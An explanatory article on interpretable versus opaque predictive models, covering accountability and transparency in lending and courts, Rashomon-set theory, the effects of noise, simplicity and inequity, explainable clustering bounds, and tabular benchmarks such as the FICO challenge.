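# Interpretable and opaque models: accuracy, transparency and accountability

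## Opaque models, interpretable models and what accountability requires

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a disease, or whether police will arrest a released prisoner again. The known facts, such as age or income, are called features. In machine learning, a computer works out the rule from past cases whose outcomes are known. Some rules fit on an index card, and a person could apply them by hand. Others contain thousands or billions of learned numbers, and even the engineers who built them cannot follow how they produced a particular answer.

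An interpretable model, such as a rule that fits on an index card, is designed so that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. An opaque model, which many writers call a "black box", is one whose workings a person cannot follow. Lenders, courts and hospitals use both kinds for decisions that affect people for years, so lawyers, statisticians and computer scientists argue over whether these institutions should give up opaque models, open them to inspection or explain them after the fact.

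The line between interpretable and opaque models is not sharp. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that one definition of interpretability can serve every field. In Rudin's account, designers of interpretable models usually restrict the model's form, for instance by allowing only a handful of features or by forcing the predicted risk to rise with every missed payment. Some models are only lightly restricted, while in others a reader can see how all the features act together.

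### How well a model predicts

Researchers compare models using two measures, accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high. If 5 borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 95% accurate but useless. AUC ("area under the ROC curve") avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a borrower who defaulted) above a random negative one (a borrower who repaid). According to the slides of Introduction to Machine Learning, a course at LMU Munich, an AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing, wherever the bank sets its cut-off.

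Suppose a model estimated the risk of default at 60% and 25% for two borrowers who later defaulted, and at 30%, 10% and 5% for three who repaid. Matching each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs. The defaulter has the higher estimate in all but one of them (25% against 30%), so the model's AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC does not reflect how much harm a mistake does or who bears it.

### One applicant, two models

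A hypothetical bank makes small personal loans. Its first model is a three-line point score, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60.

| Condition | Points for meeting it | One applicant's file | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment in the past 24 months | 40 | One missed payment | 0 |
| Debt payments below 35% of income | 35 | 28% | 35 |
| At least 24 months with the same employer | 25 | 14 months | 0 |
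| Total | 100 | | 35 |

The bank refuses the application. With the scorecard, the applicant can check the total and see two ways to reach the passing score. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, deleting it raises the total to 75. Otherwise, ten more months in the same job would raise it to exactly 60.

The bank's model reviewer can also write out all eight combinations of met and unmet conditions. Applicants pass if they meet at least two conditions and fail otherwise. The precise-looking points therefore amount to a two-out-of-three rule, and the reviewer can ask whether the bank means to lend to somebody with modest debts and a steady job but a string of missed payments. A regulator can confirm from the card alone that sex and postcode are not features, and can ask why the employment line should count against people who have just returned from caring for a child.

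The bank's second model is an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("Is income above 2,000 a month?", "Is the account older than three years?") that ends in an estimate of risk, and the ensemble averages the 500 estimates. Suppose the model uses 40 features and each file goes through ten questions per tree, or 5,000 in total. The model puts the applicant's default risk at 23%, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. A single tree is easy to follow, but nobody can keep track of how 500 combine, so the applicant learns little beyond the number. The practical way to find out whether deleting the missed payment would change the decision is to run the model again on the altered file, which the bank can do but the applicant cannot.

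The ensemble can still be checked. The reviewer can run it on 10,000 old files and count the errors. A regulator with access can feed it pairs of files that differ in one entry and compare the results. But these tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, whereas the reviewer's list of eight covers every case. The bank can also offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training, such as "the missed payment weighed most". That account may not be true of the 500 trees.

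### Too complex, or secret

Rudin counts two different things as black boxes: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps proprietary. They need different remedies. If the bank keeps the three-line card secret, the applicant knows as little as with the 500 trees, but publishing the card would fix that. If the bank publishes the full code of the ensemble, the applicant still can't follow it. The remedy for complexity is a different model or, failing that, post-hoc explanations and outside tests. Some systems need both remedies. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest, is proprietary and, by Rudin's count, uses more than 130 factors.

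In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) describe further causes of opacity. Following Burrell, they distinguish models that even experts can't understand from processes that are opaque only to people without technical training, who might just need a competent intermediary. They add "unwitting opacity", in which a bank, for example, has nothing to disclose because nobody thought to record why it chose its data or how it trained its loan officers. An organisation can also release more documents than readers can work through, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

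### Openness and accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, a definition that much of the later work on algorithms has adopted. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the bank, the forum could be a court, a regulator, an ombudsman or its own board. Publishing everything would not by itself make the bank accountable in this sense, because nobody in particular would have to read, question or judge what it published. Bovens therefore treats transparency as an important precondition of accountability, since it gives a forum information, but not as sufficient for it.

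Scholars dispute whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if no one ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequence can be a fine or a ruined reputation, and it can come indirectly, as when an ombudsman with no power to punish reports to a parliament that has it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees and gives Magna Carta as an example. Clause 61 of the 1215 charter allowed any four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and allowed the twenty-five to enforce the charter with all their might. Kun adds a last step, changes to the system itself, on the ground that accountability is meant to improve future conduct.

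Kun sometimes treats the AI as the agent that must give an account. That fits the loan case badly, because the bank can answer questions about the model's purpose and can lose its licence, while neither the card nor the ensemble can do either. Usage does vary. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public list of its AI systems, notes that in technical work accountability often means a system's capacity to trace and justify its outputs, while social scientists mean an ordinary person's ability to hold an institution responsible. The social scientists' meaning is the one that matters to a refused applicant.

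A forum also has to be able to use what it receives. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that an organisation may share all its documentation, procedures and code without achieving transparency if the relevant audience does not understand them. The applicant cannot use the code of 500 trees, but a consumer group with a statistician on its staff might be able to. Gillis and Simons, writing about European data protection law, conclude that the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom. They argue that the law should rely less on technical explanations for isolated individuals and more on oversight of whole systems.

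### Five layers of transparency

The forum often needs to see more than the model. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, warn that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Cobbe and colleagues base their alternative on English administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons. Its courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. One of their tests is whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. To apply that test to the bank, a court would look at the features the designers picked, the data they trained on, the entries in the applicant's file and what the loan officer did with the result. It could do this without understanding any of the 500 trees. This is a serious objection to the view that oversight requires interpretability,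 but it holds only where somebody kept the records.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of a system into twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure. The steps form five layers of transparency when grouped by what an outsider might want to inspect. Kaminski and Malgieri's *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR* instead sorts the explanations themselves into layers.

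| Layer of transparency | What the bank would open | Who needs it most | What stays hidden if the rest is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The card, or the code of the 500 trees | The bank's reviewer, outside researchers | Errors in the applicant's file; what staff do with the score |
| The single decision | The applicant's entries, the result and the reasons for it | The applicant, a court or ombudsman | How the bank treats everyone else |
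| Development and testing | Training data, choice of features, error rates for different groups | Regulators and auditors | Everything that happens after launch |
| Use in the organisation | Cut-offs, staff instructions, overrides, complaints | The bank's board, regulators | Why the model errs where it does |
| The public record | The system's existence, purpose and owner; audit findings | Journalists, consumer groups, legislators | Whatever the bank left out, and the details of any one refusal |

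Even if a bank fully explains a single decision, that decision cannot reveal a pattern. Cobbe and colleagues mention the Apple Card, a credit card that regulators investigated after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher limits than women. One customer's limit is not evidence for or against such a complaint. Settling it requires someone to compare many decisions, and that person usually needs the power to demand them.

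Development and use are easy to confuse because both leave a trail of documents. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *about* a system, which cover how people commissioned, built and tested it, from records *from* a system, which show how it actually ran. The bank may instruct loan officers in its manual to look again at every applicant who falls just short of the cut-off, but only the logs show whether they do. Logs can also expose staff and customers to surveillance, and a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues found evidence of employees resisting the record-keeping their organisations imposed.

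The public record is usually the least detailed layer of transparency, and the only one that reaches people who never applied for a loan. Governments can provide it through an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic systems they use. But a person who knows that a system exists may still be unable to find out how it works. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies and was refused because the system came from a third party and intellectual property law protected it.

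### What a readable model leaves out

Suppose the missed payment on the refused applicant's record belongs to a stranger with the same name. The card's arithmetic, 0 + 35 + 0, is still right, but every reader gets the same wrong total. Because the card is readable, the applicant knows which entry to dispute, whereas a customer of the ensemble would have 40 to check. Short models also leave fewer places for data-entry errors. Rudin calculates that if the people who fill in the COMPAS survey mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with 3% for three entries.

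Other faults can't be seen on the scorecard. The bank may have based its points only on customers it had accepted, so it never learned whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A branch manager may approve acquaintances who score only 35 points. The bank may sell the scores to landlords, who use them to choose tenants even though nobody tested them for that purpose. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin in places like these, outside the model.

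Kanellopoulos (2018), in *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability*, describes a real case in which a large financial institution wanted to sort its web and mobile banking users by digital literacy, so that it could offer advanced functions to skilled users and basic ones to the rest. Its team chose clustering and association rules, classical techniques that are easier to explain than a neural network. But it had no benchmark and no labelled data (users whose digital literacy was already known), so it could not tell whether the sorting was right. It also had no formal procedure for handling users whom the algorithm harmed or frustrated, and no person responsible for making sure that the algorithm worked as planned. Kanellopoulos, who works for a consultancy, judged the institution only partly in control of its own algorithm. This is one low-stakes case, and the evidence consists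 of experts' answers to a set of questions, but choosing an explainable method did not give the institution the data to check its results or a person responsible for the algorithm.

An interpretable model can still be unfair. Rudin mentions a score that the criminologist Burgess devised in 1928 to predict which offenders would break the terms of their release. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Any reader can see the prejudice in this score, which would not be true if it were spread across 500 decision trees. Removing the prejudice still requires someone with the authority to forbid the score.

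A bank choosing between the card and the ensemble therefore has two questions to answer. The first is how much less accurate the card is, if it is less accurate at all. The statistician Leo Breiman thought that accuracy generally requires complexity, while Rudin calls the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". The second is whether applicants, reviewers and regulators catch more mistakes when they can see into one or more of the five layers of transparency, and whether they can then make the bank correct them.

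## Theoretical results on when a simple model can match a complex one

Breiman invented the random forest, an ensemble of decision trees like the bank's second model. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman called this conflict the "Occam dilemma", after the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation, and recommended pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

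Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on all ten, but the size of its lead varied widely. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the single tree got 12.4% wrong and the forest 3.4%. In predicting diabetes, the figures were 25.3% and 24.2%. A picture of a letter nearly always contains enough information to identify the letter, whereas eight measurements of a patient leave much uncertainty about diabetes. Much of the later theory is based on this difference, but it doesn't fully explain the size of the forest's lead. On a small data set about types of glass, both methods made many errors and the forest still led by more than eight percentage points.

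In 2018 Rudin replied that the necessary trade-off is a myth, mainly for structured data, meaning tables whose features have a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, added a mathematical reason and an explanation of where Breiman went wrong. In Rudin's view, Breiman had compared forests with weak alternatives. In a linear model, the risk of reoffending has to change by the same amount with every year of age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, can follow that shape and still fit on a sheet of paper. Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 program that picks its questions by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. The experiments therefore showed only that CART trees are less accurate than forests, which doesn't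 establish that all small trees are.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, reported similar results in his commentary on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 features all performed the same on test data, and a large scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

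### Counting the good models

Rudin's mathematical reason starts from an observation in Breiman's own paper. Suppose an analyst has 30 features and wants the best linear model that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and Breiman noted that many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error, even though they imply quite different things about which features matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four people give conflicting accounts of one crime, and used it to warn statisticians against drawing conclusions about how nature works from a model just because it fits the data. Rudin and co-workers used the same effect to argue that if a data set has many good models, some of them may be simple.

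Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data, the past cases from which the computer learns. If f* is the model with the lowest error and θ is a small tolerance, then

Rashomon set R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

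Rashomon ratio = (number of models in R(F, θ)) / (number of models in F)

For classes with infinitely many models, volumes replace the counts.

The bank's scorecard checks three yes-or-no conditions, so there are eight kinds of applicant and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for accepting or refusing them. Suppose the bank has records of 800 borrowers, 100 of each kind, and that everyone who met at least two conditions repaid while everyone else defaulted. The two-out-of-three rule then makes no errors. Every other rule gets at least one kind of applicant wrong, so it misjudges at least 100 borrowers and has an error rate of at least 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains only the two-out-of-three rule, and the Rashomon ratio is 1/256, or about 0.4%.

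### The packing argument

Semenova and colleagues begin with an artificial case to explain why a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. A complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and the "simple" models are picked from it at random. With 526 picks, the chance of getting at least one good model exceeds 99%. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 picks.

Nobody chooses simple models at random, so the main theorem relies instead on the distance between models. Two models are close if they give similar outputs across the possible cases.

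1. Take a complex class, such as deep decision trees, and a simpler class inside it, such as shallow ones. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ.
2. Pick as many models as possible from the complex class's Rashomon set so that any two are more than 2δ apart. Call their number B.
3. Draw a ball of radius δ around each of them. The centres are more than 2δ apart, so no two balls overlap.
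4. Each ball contains a simple model, by the assumption in step 1. Because the balls don't overlap, these are B different simple models.
5. Assume also that error changes smoothly, so that two models at distance δ differ in error by at most K × δ for some constant K. Each simple model is then nearly as accurate as the good model at the centre of its ball, and if the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set, the simple model belongs to the set too.

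A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, so it contains more simple models. These models also tend to do about as well on new cases as on the training data, because a small class of models is less able to fit chance patterns in that data.

Both assumptions matter. If the shallow trees are all clustered in one part of the model space, a large Rashomon set elsewhere may contain none of them. If error varies sharply between neighbouring models, a shallow tree close to a good model may still be inaccurate. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

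"Simple" in the theorem also means only "from a smaller class", and a model from that class need not be readable. One of the approximation results the paper cites concerns models that divide the space of cases into N blocks and predict one number per block. With d features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it for 10 features takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many blocks. That is a worst case, and real data may need only a few blocks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a model small enough for a person to read.

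Semenova and colleagues suggest looking for signs of a large Rashomon set by running several quite different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well without overfitting, the set is probably large and an interpretable model is worth searching for.

### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many tables of data about people seem to have large Rashomon sets because the outcomes are noisy. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again within two years depends partly on whether he finds work, which cannot be known from the features recorded at release.

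1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is right on a share p of cases, the variance of its error on one case is p(1 − p). That is 0.0475 for a model that is 95% accurate and 0.2176 for one that is 68% accurate.
2. With more variable errors, performance on the training data becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases. A flexible model can fit the luck of the sample.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on cases held back from training, and switches to a simpler class, for instance shallower trees.
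4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models comes close to the best one, because allowing more depth adds bad trees much faster than good ones. The packing argument then suggests that a still simpler class may contain good models as well.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. Semenova and colleagues proved that variance increases and derived a bound on generalisation that worsens as it does. They simulated the analyst's choice on four data sets, where flipping more labels led the standard procedure to select shallower trees. They support the last step with a proof for decision trees, under assumptions they consider typical, and with calculations on 19 data sets. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the size of the Rashomon set is mostly experimental.

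The second and third steps also depend on how much data there is. The main term in their bound is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the variance to the number of cases, so about four and a half times as many cases can offset a rise in variance from 0.0475 to 0.2176. A small lender with noisy outcomes therefore has good reason to switch to a shallow tree, and much more reason than a credit bureau with tens of millions of files.

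Noise has another effect that extra data can't remove: it compresses the differences between models. Suppose a model would be right on a share a of cases if there were no noise, and chance then flips each outcome with probability r. The model scores a hit if it was right and the outcome stayed put, or if it was wrong and the outcome flipped:

observed accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + a(1 − 2r)

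If a complex model has a clean accuracy of 95% and a simple one has 90%, then at r = 0.3 they score 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 68% and 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 66%. The gap shrinks from five points to two. On a test set of 1,000 cases, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the bank might not notice the difference.

How reassuring this is depends on where the noise comes from. If it comes from real chance, such as a borrower losing a job, the bank actually faces the flipped outcomes and the complex model's lead really is two points. If it comes from clerical errors, the complex model is still right about five more borrowers in every hundred, but the faulty records make its lead look smaller. Both kinds of noise occur, and Semenova and colleagues cite reports of wrong labels in 8% to 38.5% of the cases in real data sets.

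The scorecard example shows how the Rashomon set grows when outcomes are more random. Suppose chance reverses 30% of outcomes within each of the eight kinds of applicant. Of the 100 borrowers of each kind, 70 then behave as expected and 30 don't, so changing the decision for one kind replaces 30 errors with 70. That adds 40 errors among 800 borrowers, or 5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when chance reverses no outcomes.

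| Outcomes reversed by chance | Accuracy of the two-out-of-three rule | Cost of changing the decision for one kind of applicant | Rules within 5 points of the best | Rashomon ratio | Accuracy of a rule with one condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 12.5 points | 1 | 0.4% | 75% |
| 30% | 70% | 5 points | 9 | 3.5% | 60% |
| 40% | 60% | 2.5 points | 37 | 14.5% | 55% |

At 40%, the set includes all three rules that use a single condition, such as "accept anyone with no missed payment". The tolerance of 5 points is generous, and the example is far tidier than real lending. But Semenova and colleagues found the same tendency when they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 real data sets and counted the good trees.

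The three one-condition rules are equally accurate but can give the same applicant different decisions. The applicant from the first section, who met only the debt condition, gets the loan under the debt rule but not under the other two. So a bank with a large Rashomon set needs a reason besides accuracy for the model it chooses.

### Where the argument stops

Some prediction problems have hardly any noise. Rudin gives the example of a photograph with a chair in it, which will always have a chair in it. She counts computer vision and language processing among these problems and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both, so the noise argument is no reason to expect a simple model to match them. A large Rashomon set can still arise without noise when the classes lie far apart. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example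 of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, which almost any method can read. The paper also describes problems in which a complicated function produces the outcomes with no randomness and the Rashomon set is tiny.

A good simple model may also exist but be impossible to find in practice. Finding the best sparse tree, rule list or scorecard with whole-number points can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. According to Rudin and colleagues, CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set. Newer software does much better on problems of ordinary size. One program took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for a credit data set with 23 features, and another, TreeFARMS, lists every good sparse tree for a data set. If a bank's analysts use tools from this decade, finding a good simple model with two dozen features is therefore easier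 than the worst case suggests.

Rudin and colleagues write that black box models have no performance advantage in these fields, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. The theorems show only that a simple model with nearly equal performance exists if certain conditions hold, and nobody can fully check those conditions. Benchmarks are needed to test whether the performance gap is small.

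### Simple rules that can always be improved

A rule can come close to the best overall accuracy and still serve some people badly. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) studied institutions that rank applicants and admit the top share. They measured each ranking by its efficiency (the average quality of those admitted) and its equity (the share of those admitted who come from a disadvantaged group). They proved that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.

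The theorem assumes that an applicant's true quality depends on the features and not on the group. It also assumes that the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one more heavily among applicants with better combinations of features, and that no two different sets of applicants have the same average quality by coincidence. A rule counts as simple if it sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. At least one cell must also contain applicants of different quality.

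Their worked example is easier to follow when applied to college admissions, with made-up percentages. Half the applicants belong to each group. In the advantaged group, 90% have strong grades and 80% have strong essays. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10% and 20%. Grades and essays are independent within each group, and only students who are strong in both succeed. For simplicity, the college ignores essays and ranks applicants by grades. Half of all applicants have strong grades. Of these, 74% would succeed and 10% come from the disadvantaged group.

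The college could instead first admit the disadvantaged applicants who are strong in both, who make up 1% of all applicants, and then fill the remaining places as before. If it has places for a quarter of the applicants, the success rate rises from 74% to 74.5% and the disadvantaged share from 10% to 11.8%. If it has places for half, the same people get in as before. The proof shows that a change of this sort always exists, either moving strong disadvantaged applicants out of a cell and up the ranking or moving weak advantaged ones down.

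That move treats two students with identical grades and essays differently because of their group. Reading the essays without regard to group would instead reduce equity. With places for 37% of applicants, the college would admit only students who succeed, but just 2.7% of them would come from the disadvantaged group, compared with 10% under the grades-only rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the group may be something an institution can lawfully consider, such as living in a poor region, but a lender barred from using sex or race couldn't make the move.

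Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem shows that if a rule ignores group membership and lumps together people of different quality, marking down the disadvantaged group would make it more accurate. Suppose that, among college applicants with strong grades, 80% of the advantaged group would succeed and 20% of the disadvantaged group. A college that can't see essays gains accuracy by marking down the disadvantaged group, whereas a college that reads them gains nothing from knowing applicants' groups. They compare this result with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

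These results are consistent with the work on Rashomon sets. A "strictly better" rule can be better by any amount. The college's improved rule raised the success rate by half a point, so a Rashomon set with a tolerance of one point would contain both rules. Rudin and colleagues add that Kleinberg and Mullainathan simplify a function that is already fixed, where some loss is expected, while an analyst with noisy records has to estimate the function from the data. The cell-based definition also excludes some interpretable models, such as a generalised additive model that uses every feature, which doesn't group applicants in this way.

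The reply works better for accuracy than for equity. A college rule that wrongly rejected every disadvantaged applicant who was strong in both would lose only one point of overall accuracy, so it too could belong to the Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues propose searching the set for its fairest model. This is sensible if the institution measures errors by group, but a small gap in overall accuracy gives it no reason to do so.

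### What readable clusters cost

Mathematicians have worked out almost exactly how much worse an interpretable model can be at one task, clustering. Clustering sorts cases into k groups without using known outcomes, as the financial institution in Kanellopoulos's case did with its banking customers. The k-medians version gives each group a centre and minimises the total distance from all cases to the centres of their groups. The best grouping can have slanted boundaries that combine many features. An explainable clustering instead uses a decision tree in which each question compares one feature with a threshold ("older than 40?") and each leaf is one group. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio of the total distance for the best such tree to the total distance for the best unrestricted clustering.

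Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that this price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

which is 2 for two groups, about 3.1 for five and about 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data on which every tree costs roughly ln k times the optimum, so no cleverer method could do much better in the worst case. There are no noisy outcomes here to blur the comparison, and the loss is real.

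The bound comes from a simple method that starts with a good unrestricted clustering and repeatedly draws random thresholds that separate some of its centres, until every centre has its own leaf. Consider a case at distance 1 from its own centre and at a large distance D from the k − 1 others, which all lie in different directions. While j of the other centres remain, the next cut separates the case from its own centre with a probability of about 1/(jD), and the case is then assigned to a centre at distance D. The expected extra distance at that stage is about 1/j, and summing over the stages gives the sum in the formula. The hard part of the proof was to show that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

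For k-means, which squares the distances, requiring a readable tree increases the error more. Gupta and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the error grows by a factor between a multiple of k and a multiple of k ln ln k. Richer trees can reproduce any k-means clustering with no added error, as *SpEx* (2025) notes, but they are arguably harder to explain.

Good trees are hard to find here too. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a clustering error much below ½ ln k times that of the best tree, even when some tree has low error. But *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent proved that a method without randomness can reach Gupta and colleagues' bound for k-medians when the number of groups or of features is fixed.

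Worst cases may be rare in practice. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that when the data come from well-separated groups with few extreme values, the best explainable k-medians clustering is nearly as good as the best unrestricted one, even with many groups.

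## Benchmarks on tabular data

Researchers measure the performance gap by training interpretable and opaque models on the same tables and comparing their errors on cases held back from training. The result depends partly on how well the analyst builds the interpretable model. Since Breiman's experiments, computer scientists have found better ways to build trees, scorecards and additive models.

### Searching for the best tree or scorecard

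CART, the program behind Breiman's single trees, builds each tree greedily. On the bank's loan files, it would split first on the question that best separates defaulters from repayers, then on the best question within each branch, without revising earlier splits. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition separates defaulters from repayers on its own, so CART may test neither, although a tree that tests both makes no errors.

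Programs for optimal sparse trees compare whole trees, looking for the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The analyst sets λ, the penalty for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of all cases to be worth adding. Checking every tree would take far too long, so a program such as GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) relies on bounds. If the error and leaf penalties from the finished part of a tree already add up to more than the total for the best complete tree found so far, no completion of it can do better, and the program skips them all.

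Scorecards pose a similar problem. An analyst can fit a logistic regression, which gives each condition a decimal weight, and then round the weights to whole points. But if three conditions have weights of 0.4 each and a fourth has 1.0, the three together outweigh the fourth before rounding and add nothing to the score afterwards. A card with 1, 1, 1 and 2 points would have kept the right order. Newer methods therefore search directly among cards with small whole-number points and minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for each condition used. Seminar slides from appliedAI, a German AI institute, include a card of this type that estimates hospital patients' risk of seizures with an AUC of 0.819. Doctors add one or two points for each of six signs.

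### One curve per feature

A generalised additive model can use every feature and still be readable. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, its formula is

log-odds of default = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of default and the chance of repayment. β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. The last sum covers a few pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, for instance when a missed payment matters less for people with little debt. An analyst can plot each pair as a heat map. With 40 features there are 780 possible pairs, so the model stays readable only if the analyst includes only a few.

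If the bank fitted such a model without pairs, the refused applicant's result might look like this:

| Term | Applicant's entry | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.2 |
| Missed payments in the past 24 months | 1 | +1.0 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 28% | −0.3 |
| Time with the same employer | 14 months | +0.3 |
| Total | | −1.2 |

Log-odds of −1.2 correspond to a risk of 23%, which is above the bank's limit of 20%. If the curve for missed payments is at −0.2 for people with none, deleting the mistaken entry lowers the total to −2.4 and the risk to 8%. The applicant can work this out from the printed curves without asking the bank to run the model again.

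The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used additive model, and the city of Amsterdam tested one for screening welfare applications. It descends from *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), a comparison of ways to fit additive models in which curves built from small decision trees gave the best predictions. Training an EBM goes as follows:

1. Start with every curve flat, so that each past borrower gets the average risk.
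2. Calculate the error left over for each borrower, which is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted risk.
3. Take one feature, such as the age of the account, and fit a tree with a few leaves to those errors. The tree may ask only about that feature.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, such as 0.01, and add the result to that feature's curve.
5. Recalculate the errors and move to the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and continue for thousands of rounds.
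6. Once the curves stop improving predictions on held-back cases, freeze them. Find the pairs of features that would explain most of the remaining error, and fit their joint terms in the same way.

The result may contain far more trees than the bank's 500, but a person can still follow it because all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve. When two features, such as income and rent, rise and fall together, small steps in rotation divide the effect between them, whereas one full-sized step would attribute all of it to whichever feature came first. The division is partly arbitrary, though, and someone who looks at the income curve can't tell how much of the effect of rent it includes.

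An EBM's curves rise and fall in steps because a tree gives the same output everywhere between two thresholds. Steps suit effects that change abruptly, for example at a legal age limit. *GAMI-Net* (2020) presents an additive model that uses small neural networks to produce smooth curves, which suit gradual effects better. On 20 regression data sets (where the outcome is a quantity, such as a price), the two models predicted about equally well.

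### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines as part of a competition. Entrants had to use an opaque model to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, and then explain the model. A team at Duke University that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead. The team sorted the 23 features into groups, gave each group a subscore and combined the subscores into an estimate of risk, so that a loan officer could examine one group at a time.

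The additive model was 73.8% accurate, with an AUC of 0.806. The best opaque models had an accuracy of about 73% and an AUC of about 0.80. On a test set of 2,000 such files, chance alone shifts accuracy by about one percentage point either way, so the difference is too small to separate the models. All the models misclassified roughly one borrower in four, which fits the argument that noisy outcomes narrow the gap between interpretable and opaque models.

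The data also suited a simple model. FICO's analysts had already condensed each credit history into summaries, such as the percentage of accounts that were never overdue. A complex model might have had more to find in raw transaction records. One of the 23 features, the "external risk estimate", also combines other risk markers. If a borrower is refused because of that estimate, nobody outside the credit industry can break it down to explain why.

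### Twenty data sets, and 216

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets. They tried many settings for each model, for a total of 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model on each data set. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on such data. An earlier comparison by several of the same researchers, which they summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reached the same conclusion with five additive models and six traditional ones.

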